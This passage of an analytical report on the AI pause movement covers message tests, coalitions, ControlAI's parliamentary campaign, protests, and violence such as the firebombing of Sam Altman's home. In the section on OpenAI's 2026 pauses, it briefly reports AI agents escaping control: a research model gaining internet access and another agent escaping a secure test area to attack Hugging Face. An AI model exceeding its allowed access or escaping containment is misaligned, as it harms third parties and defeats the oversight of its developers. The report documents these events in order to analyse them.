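Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. These theories come from other fields, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that the theories apply to AI.

Nuclear war is a counterexample, since it frightened millions of people into joining campaigns although it had never destroyed a civilisation. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in the 1980s had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of their own cities. This is a reasonable answer, but it implies that extinction is a weak theme only while it seems abstract. A serious accident with an AI system, or a series of alarming statements by people who build such systems,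 could make it seem less abstract.

Both message tests took place before the resignations of September 2026 and the surge in sign-ups to PauseAI UK, and nobody appears to have repeated either test since. The surge followed warnings about extinction, not about jobs or electricity bills, so extinction warnings can move some people when they come from a surprising source.

An average score can also hide a committed minority, and neither test checked for one. The founding community joined because of extinction risk, and Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that its members are unusual in being able to think about messages on that risk without pushing them away. A message that recruits one dedicated organiser out of a hundred people and has no effect on the rest could be more useful to a small group than one that leads ten to sign a petition.

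Some critics say extinction messages distract the public from harms AI is already causing. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in experiments, published in 2025, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Messages about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. A campaign about extinction is therefore unlikely to undermine one about biased software or job losses.

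This result is compatible with the message tests, since people can become more worried about extinction after reading about it and still be more willing to act on something else. But it counts against the idea, which Trippenbach and colleagues come close to suggesting, that most people cannot take in the message at all. It also means that campaigners need not fear that one kind of message will cancel out the other, though they may lack the money or time to use both.

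### From other harms to a pause

The argument for talking about other harms is that more people will act because of jobs, children or data centres than because of extinction, and that those people will then support an AI pause or at least make one more likely. The message tests support the first claim, with the reservations above, but no study appears to have tested the second.

Social Change Lab's petition was for AI regulation, so most opponents of a pause could sign it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages were compelling, and Hoes and Gilardi measured concern. Pollsters asked people for their opinions on a pause, but did not first persuade a randomly chosen group of them to care about a different harm.

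A message that gets more people to act could still win fewer supporters for a pause. For example, if a message about children gets ten in a hundred people to act, and one of those ten comes to support a pause, the campaign gains one supporter for every hundred people it reaches. If a message about extinction gets only two in a hundred to act but both support a pause, it gains two. But if three of the ten people moved by the message about children came to support a pause, that message would be the better choice. Existing studies give some idea of how much messages differ in getting people to act, but no idea of how many of those people come to support a pause.

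The crossover may be low, because most everyday harms have a remedy that is easier to get than a pause and suits the people affected better. Parents worried about chatbots can ask for age limits, and residents who object to a data centre can ask the council to reject it. Halting work on more capable models would do little about a chatbot already on a child's phone, or an employer replacing staff with software it has already bought. It would help with harms that depend on further progress, such as the loss of jobs that today's systems cannot yet do, and it might reduce demand for new data centres.

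Trippenbach and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They hope that anger about a specific harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, will lead to general measures like safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also reduce catastrophic risks. They compare this to how air quality, wildlife and energy became a single cause called "the environment". But they call the outcome "contingent" and accept that the effort could stall at age restrictions or other shallow measures. Even complete success would produce testing and audits, which is roughly what most voters preferred to a ban in the AI Policy Institute's survey. Those measures might be a step towards a pause, or they might satisfy the public enough that it stops asking for more.

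The only hint here of whether concern spreads from one AI issue to others comes from data centres, which people have mobilised against on a large scale. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* reports that 61% of American adults opposed new data centres in their area, 12 points more than in February and March. Their broader views of AI stayed stable over the same period, which suggests that local opposition does not easily turn into general alarm about the technology. However, a few months may be too short for those views to change, and stable averages could conceal changes among the people who campaigned.

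Mobilisation over other harms could still help without changing anyone's mind about a pause. If AI becomes an issue that decides elections, politicians will look for something to offer, and a pause bill that already exists would be one option. Some politicians will connect other harms to a pause themselves. William Lawrence, who won a Democratic nomination for Congress in Michigan partly by campaigning on fears about data centres, has called for a pause on both data centres and the development of AI models. Voters who backed such a candidate because of their electricity bills would be supporting a pause whether or not they cared about it, though they might also be the first to lose interest if the data centre went elsewhere.

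The Seismic survey also raises doubt about whether the people easiest to mobilise would broaden the movement. Seismic sorted its respondents into 20 groups by their attitudes and picked out those who were both worried about AI and likely to take political action. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend starting with two of them. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are highly educated, use AI a lot and often have technical jobs. "World Guardians" are older, more affluent than average and socially progressive. Seismic estimates that the groups contain 20.2 million and 31.2 million people respectively across the five countries, so recruiting even a small share would make the pause movement far larger. But the first group seems much like the founding community, and neither group is short of money or education. A campaign that followed this advice could bring in very few of the poorer people whom the survey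 found to be more worried.

The second step would not be difficult to test directly. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs, children, data centres or extinction, or to read nothing, and then invite them to sign one of two real petitions, for safety standards or for an international pause. A month later, they could ask the same people whether they still supported a pause and had done anything about it. One group could read about an everyday harm and then about extinction, to test whether the first message makes people more receptive to the second. With samples as large as those in these studies, the trial would probably cost tens of thousands of dollars. Social Change Lab asked for $52,750 for its whole project, including six months' salary for a researcher.

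## AI coalitions since 2025: what broader alliances have gained and cost

Since 2025, people worried that AI could cause human extinction have been on the same side as state governors, trade unionists, farmers, illustrators and conservative broadcasters. These alliances, some deliberate and some accidental, give a rough idea of what different allies bring to a campaign about AI and what they want in return. But the well-known cases may not be typical, and most alliances that failed left no record.

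### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The clearest victory came from an alliance in which pause campaigners played very little part. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors, children's safety groups, unions and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which has a large music industry, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions for some state AI laws, then abandoned the deal when critics said the exemptions were too weak. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

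The margin overstates how solid the opposition was. After Blackburn withdrew, the moratorium's supporters no longer had the votes, and many of them joined the majority, including Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading Senate advocate.

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht credits the result to genuine popular opposition, which Blackburn and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, made visible to senators. He says PauseAI contributed very little compared with Bannon. The deal collapsed when Blackburn changed position after the criticism. This timing supports the view that outside pressure mattered, but it does not show which of the many critics persuaded her.

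The moratorium's opponents could work together without agreeing on what AI policy should be. Each group wanted to protect a different set of state laws, and defeating the moratorium protected all of those laws. A pause would be harder to achieve, because the allies would have to agree on a single law. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws by other means.

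### The superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a much shorter statement. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there was strong public support for building it and broad scientific consensus that developers could do so safely.

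The unlikely group of signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Bannon and his fellow conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. More than 100,000 members of the public also signed.

In Lohmann's signalling model, a list like this should impress politicians more than another list of computer scientists, because hardly anyone would have expected Bannon and Rice to sign the same thing. But signing takes little effort, and most of the famous signatories were acting as individuals, without committing an organisation's staff or voters to the campaign. Skocpol identified a similar weakness in the alliance behind the American climate bill.

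The statement could attract such different people partly because it left out what they would have disagreed on. It did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, whether it needed a treaty, or how regulators would recognise a system close to the limit. PauseAI's own proposal covers these points, but it includes an international agency with power over American companies, which Bannon's listeners might object to.

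*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that by September 2026 legislators in both the United States and Britain had proposed bills to ban superintelligent AI. The statement may have helped by giving the bills' sponsors a simple request that respected people had signed. But in the eleven months after the statement, AI systems had become much more capable and had caused some alarming incidents, so the bills might have appeared without it.

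### Local opposition to data centres

Campaigns against data centres have mobilised far more people than campaigns for a pause, and they often win. Data Center Watch, which tracks the American opposition, counted $64 billion of developments that local campaigns had helped to block or delay by March 2025, including $46 billion that were delayed. The opponents included Republicans and Democrats, and usually objected to noise, water use, electricity prices or tax breaks.

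Local opponents of data centres make a simple request that a nearby authority has the power to grant. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of a large proposed data centre. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. The developer then redesigned it to use less water and continued outside the city limits. The residents had succeeded in protecting their water supply, but the computing capacity could still be built.

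British campaigners have had mixed results too. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Socialist Worker, 2026) describes a campaign against a data centre and battery site near Great Torrington, in north Devon. One campaigner says hundreds of people have attended public meetings there. A local farmer and councillor is worried about water after a severe drought, though the developer says its cooling system will not drain local supplies. In east London, a campaigner from Nijjor Manush said the housing minister had pushed through a Brick Lane development that includes a data centre, despite objections from residents and the local council.

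Opposition to data centres appeals to pause campaigners because training frontier AI requires enormous computing capacity. If enough places refused data centres, AI progress could slow even if residents weren't worried about extinction. In December 2025 more than 230 American environmental and community groups called for a national moratorium on new data centres. This would differ from a pause on AI development because companies could still train more capable models in existing data centres or build new ones abroad. Hospitals and banks that wanted more capacity for ordinary computing would also have to wait.

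### The London marches and an old division

Campaigners against present harms, such as biased software, surveillance and the theft of artists' work, have long distrusted those focused on extinction. When the pause letter appeared in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues responded that it distracted attention from what AI companies were already doing to people. Many people in the founding community thought that even serious present harms were minor compared with the end of humanity. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that worrying about one kind of harm does not stop the public from worrying about the other, but campaigners still have to compete for money, volunteers and space in legislation.

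The march through King's Cross on 28 February 2026 was an attempt to overcome this. PauseAI advertised it as the first coalition march by AI activist groups. Its main partner, Pull the Plug, was a few months old. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, who used to work on film stories, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, founded the group and wanted a popular movement. Two other activist groups, Assemble and Mad Youth Organise, also took part.

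The partners asked for different things. PauseAI (2026) wanted the heads of AI companies to back a pause publicly, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Pull the Plug wanted legally binding citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public would decide how AI should develop. These demands are compatible, but an assembly might decide against a pause.

Transformer estimated the crowd at 300 at the march's peak, while Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), written by a volunteer who took part, put the number in the thousands, which no other account supports.

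The alliance brought in new people. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came because they thought AI was copying their work and replacing them. Many marchers talked about data centres and water. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was widely covered that week, but the marchers whom Transformer's reporter asked about it had not been following it. This suggests that the call to march probably reached people outside the founding community.

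Some of those people had little interest in a pause. One musician suggested licensing legitimate uses of AI. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a large legal case against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. But the Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a mother and creative worker, wrote afterwards that the marchers had been "asking for a pause". She had come through a different movement and left repeating PauseAI's demand, although one person's account is not enough to tell how common that was.

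By the autumn the two main partners were leading separate marches. On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's march, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion took much the same route to Downing Street, with giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Socialist Worker and Mills both reported hundreds of people, and police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. A coach brought 35 of the data-centre campaigners from north Devon. A student spoke about graduating into a stagnant economy, and the head of technology at the Good Law Project, which campaigns through the courts, joined the march.

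The December march covered a broader range of allies and issues than February's. In *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, Pull The Plug invited people to join climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student blocs. It listed misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft, pressure on public services and environmental damage as concerns, and asked the government to regulate AI and make decisions about it more democratically. The text did not mention a pause or extinction, although one placard at the march read "Stop AI before it stops us".

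Holding separate marches could mean that the alliance has weakened, or just that each group can now fill its own march. It also gave the campaigners two chances at news coverage. But it is unclear how many of the December marchers support an AI pause.

### ControlAI's small professional campaign

ControlAI has won a good deal of support in Parliament with a handful of staff and very few marches. In late 2024 it began writing to British politicians it did not know and offering them private briefings. By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed its statement, 93 from the Commons or the Lords and 32 from devolved legislatures. ControlAI lists Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds among the supporters.

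lgonza and a co-author examined the campaign in detail for the Effective Altruism Forum. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff founded and which works with it, as they acknowledge. They report that almost half of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. By comparison, its British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails to politicians, which led to perhaps five to ten signatures.

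They also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The table shows three of these, with a separate row for ControlAI's supporters at Westminster.

| Campaign | What politicians supported | Supporters | Time | Supporters per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | Binding rules on the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | 94 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | The same | 93 | 16 months | 70 |
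| People's Pledge | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 |
| The Big Ask | A law to cut greenhouse gas emissions | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 |

lgonza and the co-author put ControlAI level with the People's Pledge, but they counted members of devolved legislatures for ControlAI and only MPs for the People's Pledge. Counting Westminster alone, ControlAI was somewhat slower. That is still impressive for an issue few politicians had thought about, especially since the other campaigns were well known and fairly successful.

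ControlAI's efficiency is harder to judge. The comparison divides all the signatures among about three advisers, which gives 31 per adviser per year. But ControlAI employed between nine and 15 people, some of whom worked on publicity or in other countries. Counting all of them would give between six and ten signatures per person per year.

Politicians who sign the statement also commit to less than a pause. They agree that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to deliver the binding regulation it promised, but they could still settle for compulsory safety tests. Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, leads the campaign in Parliament. In an interview for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she defined success as recognition of the threat, with guardrails,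 and serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. Someone who wanted to halt frontier AI everywhere might not welcome that investment.

The campaign has nevertheless led to action in Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with input from ControlAI, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

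ControlAI has shown that politicians will pay attention to extinction risk without a mass movement, but not that a small professional team can get a law passed against the government's wishes. The Big Ask, the campaign that led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and had more than 100 allied organisations. Zero Hour has collected almost twice as many signatures as ControlAI and is still campaigning for its bill.

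### Whether to build a movement

Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing alliances at the advocacy group Humans First, thinks good arguments about extinction will never be enough to defeat the AI industry. Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by AI executives and investors, had reported raising more than $75 million by spring 2026 and claimed $140 million. McCoy told Transformer that AI safety could match this kind of power only if it was "allied to constituencies who can lend their power together".

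McCoy also argues that the people AI has already harmed will fight hardest, because they have the most immediate reason to. He expects Congress to pass laws on AI anyway, and says only the organised groups that turn up will shape them. He traces lost jobs, surveillance, data centres and extinction risk to the same cause, which is that billionaires have too much power and nobody to restrain them.

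John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, mainly worries about extinction but thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination". He gives the example of a father in Ohio who is uneasy about AI at his office, lives near a school with a data centre being built behind it, and has a child who spends hours on ChatGPT. Sherman wants people like this to talk to their neighbours about AI, because he thinks they would be more persuasive than strangers who use technical vocabulary. He thinks most people already dislike the idea of superintelligence and need to hear that they can do something about it.

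The strongest partner in an alliance usually has the most say over its demands, which weakens McCoy's argument. If a union brings 100,000 members and a pause group brings 1,000, the union can insist on job protection and drop the demand for a pause when negotiations get hard. Also, if the problem is unaccountable billionaires, as McCoy argues, public ownership of AI companies might solve it without a pause, but a publicly owned laboratory could still lose control of a powerful system.

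Leicht expects this kind of takeover. He argues that a movement needs simple ideas that appeal to many people, and that the most appealing ideas near AI safety are about corporations, inequality and the environment. Recruits who join for those reasons will stay for them and gradually set the movement's goals. A movement with obvious successes to point to could resist this. Road safety campaigners, for example, could move from seat belts to speed limits and still measure their progress by counting deaths, but AI safety campaigners have no comparable way to show that they have lowered the risk of extinction.

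Leicht also thinks popular movements are too slow to change their demands. The best policy depends on changing technical details, such as how much of a model's ability comes from its initial training and how close Chinese developers are to the frontier. Supporters tend to see a new demand as a betrayal of the old one. He gives a pause at the level of GPT-4 and a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations as examples of demands that had already become unworkable. Both are in PauseAI's formal proposal.

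This is a good criticism of the proposal but a weaker one of the campaign. Few people march because of a particular threshold for arithmetic operations, and PauseAI could replace it without most of its supporters noticing. Leicht says the campaign for Britain to leave the EU succeeded by uniting very different people around one policy. He thinks AI safety has no demand as ambitious as that, but a worldwide pause surely is one. His argument therefore works better against a movement for AI safety in general, which might ask for transparency rules one year and licensing the next. It would apply to PauseAI if a pause stopped being the right policy, since an organisation with that name could hardly campaign for anything else.

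According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, having the main demand in the organisation's name makes it harder for anyone to distort its goals, even when watering them down would bring short-term benefits. The London marches are consistent with this. PauseAI did not change its demand to suit Pull the Plug, which drew up a different list of demands for its own march in December. However, the name does not protect an alliance's demands in the same way, because the other partners have their own names.

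Leicht's most original objection is that building a movement could make real public support look manufactured. A senator listens to 5,000 angry callers mainly because they may represent many more people who feel the same but have not called. The calls are much weaker evidence of wider opinion if wealthy donors worried about AI paid organisers to find the callers. Opponents could then dismiss all public concern as manufactured, including concern that would have existed without the donors. Leicht thinks this would have weakened the opposition to the 2025 moratorium if safety groups had spent the previous months organising the populist right.

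The reasoning is close to Lohmann's, and opponents do accuse AI protests of being manufactured. In September 2026, Eastman (2026) made this accusation in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, about protests in San Francisco, in Poland and at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle. But hostile commentators call many protests manufactured, and the label matters only if politicians believe it. The money involved is also modest. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. And sign-ups surged that September in response to news about resignations and rogue AI agents, which no donor had arranged.

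As an alternative, Leicht recommends separate groups that each speak for one constituency on an issue it already cares about. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned for laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Similar groups could represent workers or artists. They would be hard to take over, because their members share a clear interest. They would also avoid the guilt by association that worries Leicht a good deal, since nobody could blame a group of illustrators for something done by people who fear extinction from AI.

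Leicht's position is closer to McCoy's than it first appears. Both want organised constituencies with their own reasons to care about AI, and the alliance against the moratorium was made up of such groups. They disagree about whether safety advocates should openly join these groups in a single movement. Leicht also doesn't address a weakness in his plan. A group that truly speaks for illustrators will campaign for copyright and would have no reason to ask for an AI pause. If safety donors funded it hoping it would call for one, it would be easier to accuse of being fake than PauseAI, which is open about what it wants.

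PauseAI's leaders respond to arguments for quiet lobbying by saying that many politicians already agree with them but lack the public support to act. One of their examples is Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who has asked for more public support. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes how the organisation might supply it with 10,000 dedicated volunteers, including 20 in each constituency who would all turn up to meet their MP. Britain has 650 constituencies, so this would take 13,000 volunteers. The model is the American sugar lobby, which once kept a politician's phone ringing for five weeks.

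The sugar lobby is a revealing example because it is a narrow interest group with members in many districts. The callers told the politician that their jobs making pumps, plugs and boxes depended on sugar. PauseAI would have to find people who cared as much about a danger that has not yet harmed them. If it could, a few thousand of them in the right places might have more influence than a much larger march in London.

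### What pause advocates have obtained

No government has adopted an AI pause, but pause advocates and their allies have obtained debates, bills, a long list of supportive politicians and much more public attention than they had in 2024. Some of these gains are easy to trace to particular campaigns. Politicians signed ControlAI's statement after its staff briefed them, and PauseAI UK proposed MPs' December 2025 debate on AI safety and drafted some of the speeches.

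The changes at OpenAI are more dramatic and much harder to explain. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing they had adequate safeguards.

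The September pause began three days after Stop the AI Race held a rally in the same city as OpenAI's headquarters, but only about two dozen people attended, and OpenAI had a more pressing reason to stop. One of its research models had gained limited access to the internet, as the company explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. In July, according to Ahmed, another OpenAI agent had already escaped from a secure test area and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Losing control of its own software twice in a few months gave OpenAI good reason to stop and check its security, even without a protest.

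Protest is a slightly more plausible influence on the November proposal. Like the pledge that Stop the AI Race requested in March, the proposal depends on other companies joining. By then OpenAI faced resignations at AI companies, bills to ban superintelligence and a public that had become much more worried. Pause groups may have contributed to some of that pressure, and their demand may have made limits seem like a reasonable compromise. OpenAI could equally have wanted to prevent stricter laws or ensure its rivals slowed down too. The proposal would let development continue as long as companies could justify each step, which is much less than PauseAI wants.

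Better evidence could come from people who took part in the decisions, or from internal documents showing whether anyone mentioned the protests. Researchers could also check whether the companies that campaigners targeted became more cautious than similar companies they left alone. Such a difference would be some evidence that the campaigns worked, but activists tend to target the most prominent companies, which politicians and journalists also watch most closely.

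Incidents also explain much of the campaigns' own growth. Foot quotes Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK as saying the organisation had grown steadily for three years, "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". When the resignations and the hacking, neither of which PauseAI UK had caused, sent worried people looking for something to join, it already had a website, trained volunteers and a clear demand. European campaigners against GM crops had benefited similarly from the mad cow disease crisis.

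British ministers have been slower to respond. Burnham appointed an AI minister who attends cabinet, which Berger welcomed as a sign that he took the subject seriously. But *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

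## Radical action and violence around AI: effects on pause groups

Stop AI has blocked OpenAI's doors, one of Stop AI's founders allegedly threatened OpenAI's staff, and a young man with no position in any campaign group allegedly threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. These events pose different problems for a group like PauseAI, though commentators often treat them as one. Because Stop AI announces its blockades, PauseAI can make clear beforehand that it doesn't break the law. The attack on Altman's home was unannounced, and PauseAI had to explain afterwards why the suspect had been posting on its chat server.

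### Blockades, a hunger strike and a jail sentence

Before its sit-in at OpenAI's gate on 21 October 2024, Stop AI claimed that a few people could "very easily" stop artificial general intelligence by repeatedly blocking AI offices and data centres. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser was more cautious. He or she expected the blockade to annoy OpenAI and attract attention, after which many other communities would have to join in. The organiser also refused to work with anyone whose plans were not peaceful.

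The best-documented blockade took place on 22 February 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026), protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers cut the chain. KTVU's *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* reports three arrests.

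The defendants did not deny what they had done. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reports that they took their misdemeanour charges to court to publicise their cause. In November 2025, a member of their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre, according to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

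In June 2026 a jury convicted one of the protesters, Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, of trespassing, interfering with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She received a 14-day sentence, with about a week left after time served, according to Al Bawaba's *First person jailed for protesting AI is woman aged 69* (2026). The headline is accurate only if "jailed" means serving a sentence, because Guido Reichstadter, one of Stop AI's founders, had entered the same county jail in December 2025, accused of violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI.

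Reichstadter had also gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in September 2025. Transformer counted three people on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices that month, and KALW's *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins* (2025) lists a 30-day hunger strike among Stop AI's actions. The experiments on blockades are a poor guide to how the public would react to a hunger strike, which shows great commitment without blocking anyone's way.

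Stop AI is still small. About 20 members joined Kaufmyn before a court appearance, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. But it is no longer the only group willing to risk arrest. In August 2026 police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington, according to GeekWire's *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*. Common Dreams (2026) quotes one protester's worries about clean drinking water and jobs after college. The public could therefore judge PauseAI by the conduct of people who have never asked for a pause.

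### The alleged threats of November 2025

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place. Goldman reports that callers had told police that Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other founder, was threatening to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people". OpenAI circulated pictures of the suspect and told staff to remove their badges when leaving the building and not to wear clothes with the company's logo. According to *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a senior member of the company's security team said there was no indication of an active threat.

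Stop AI alleged that Kirchner had assaulted another member and made statements renouncing non-violence. The group said it feared that he would get a weapon and use it against AI companies' employees. It denounced him and said it had warned the authorities and the companies. Goldman identifies the member Kirchner allegedly assaulted as Matthew Hall, one of Stop AI's leaders, and reports that Kirchner was still missing in April 2026. The allegations against Kirchner remain unproven.

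The episode undermined Stop AI's main defence, its commitment to non-violence, because the man accused of abandoning that commitment had co-founded the group. Stop AI later said it had removed both founders in 2025. Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly* reports that the group explained the removals by citing the founders' "provocative statements regarding violence". But a photo caption in Gazetteer SF's 2026 report on Kaufmyn's trial still called Reichstadter a Stop AI activist.

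Transformer reported that PauseAI had organised a protest in 2024 with the man whom Stop AI accused of making threats. PauseAI US responded that it had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI's founding. Both can be true if the protest came before Stop AI was founded, but that distinction is hard to explain to a reporter during a security scare.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of the attack. They allege that less than an hour later he hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told security guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside.

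Police arrested him there. They found kerosene, a lighter and a document about "our impending extinction", according to *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026). The FBI alleges that the document also discussed killing Altman and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2026) accuses Moreno-Gama of possessing an unregistered firearm (a legal category that includes firebombs) and of damaging property with explosives. California has charged him separately with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026). On 5 May, he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. A judge accepted that he might be seriously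 mentally ill but kept him in custody as a danger to the public, according to Courthouse News.

His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. In July the state court heard that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which means treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not asking for it at that point. A judge was due to decide at a preliminary hearing on 19 August whether there was enough evidence for a trial (Rodríguez, 2026, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*).

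It is also uncertain whether the suspect acted alone. In June, police were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout and who they thought might be a co-conspirator (Maxwell, 2026, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama had been in contact with both groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public server on Discord, a chat platform, about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had found one ambiguous and warned him. PauseAI said he had held no role, joined no campaigns and attended no events. Goldman quotes a message from December 2025, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act," which could equally refer to protest or violence.

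Stop AI said he had introduced himself on its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after members told him it would. He had also discussed "Luigi-ing tech CEOs" with the hosts of a podcast, according to Duffy. The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of murdering the head of an American health insurer.

### How moderate groups kept their distance

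PauseAI condemned the attack, banned Moreno-Gama from its server and published the facts above. It also disclosed that a moderator had started deleting his messages, as usually happens after a ban, but stopped when the organisation realised that investigators might need them. The disclosure was embarrassing, but probably less damaging than if a journalist had discovered the deletions. The Future of Life Institute and Stop AI also condemned the violence.

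Holly Elmore of PauseAI US emphasised her break with Stop AI's founders over illegal protest. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. When the attack happened, she was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress. She then had to divide her time between that work and questions about a man she had no reason to connect closely with her group. This was a small burden on PauseAI US, whether or not anyone thought worse of the group.

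PauseAI also argued that organised protest makes violence less likely, because it gives frightened people something peaceful to do and puts them among others who will urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a similar case for her group. In an interview in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*, Agustín Covarrubias of Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on AI risk, did not blame the AI safety community. But Covarrubias accepted that people could misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and wanted continuous work to prevent it.

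An earlier case involved only words. In 2025 the Center for AI Safety, which had organised a well-known 2023 statement on extinction risk, hired the podcaster John Sherman as its director of public engagement. It soon parted ways with him after it emerged that he had once described burning down AI labs as the "proper reaction" to AI risk, Transformer reported. Sherman stayed in the movement and founded an organisation to tell the general public about extinction risk.

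He had also interviewed Elmore for a documentary in 2024. After the attack on Altman's home, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter critical of AI safety groups, cited Elmore's words in that film as an example of rhetoric that raises the stakes. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence. Even after a moderate group cuts ties with someone, critics can still point to that person's other connections in the movement.

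### Blame and approval

Some opponents tried to connect peaceful campaigners with the attack. A few online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "doomers" (people who warn of AI catastrophe) should look at "what they have helped incite". San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, called for reflection on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, without blaming anyone by name.

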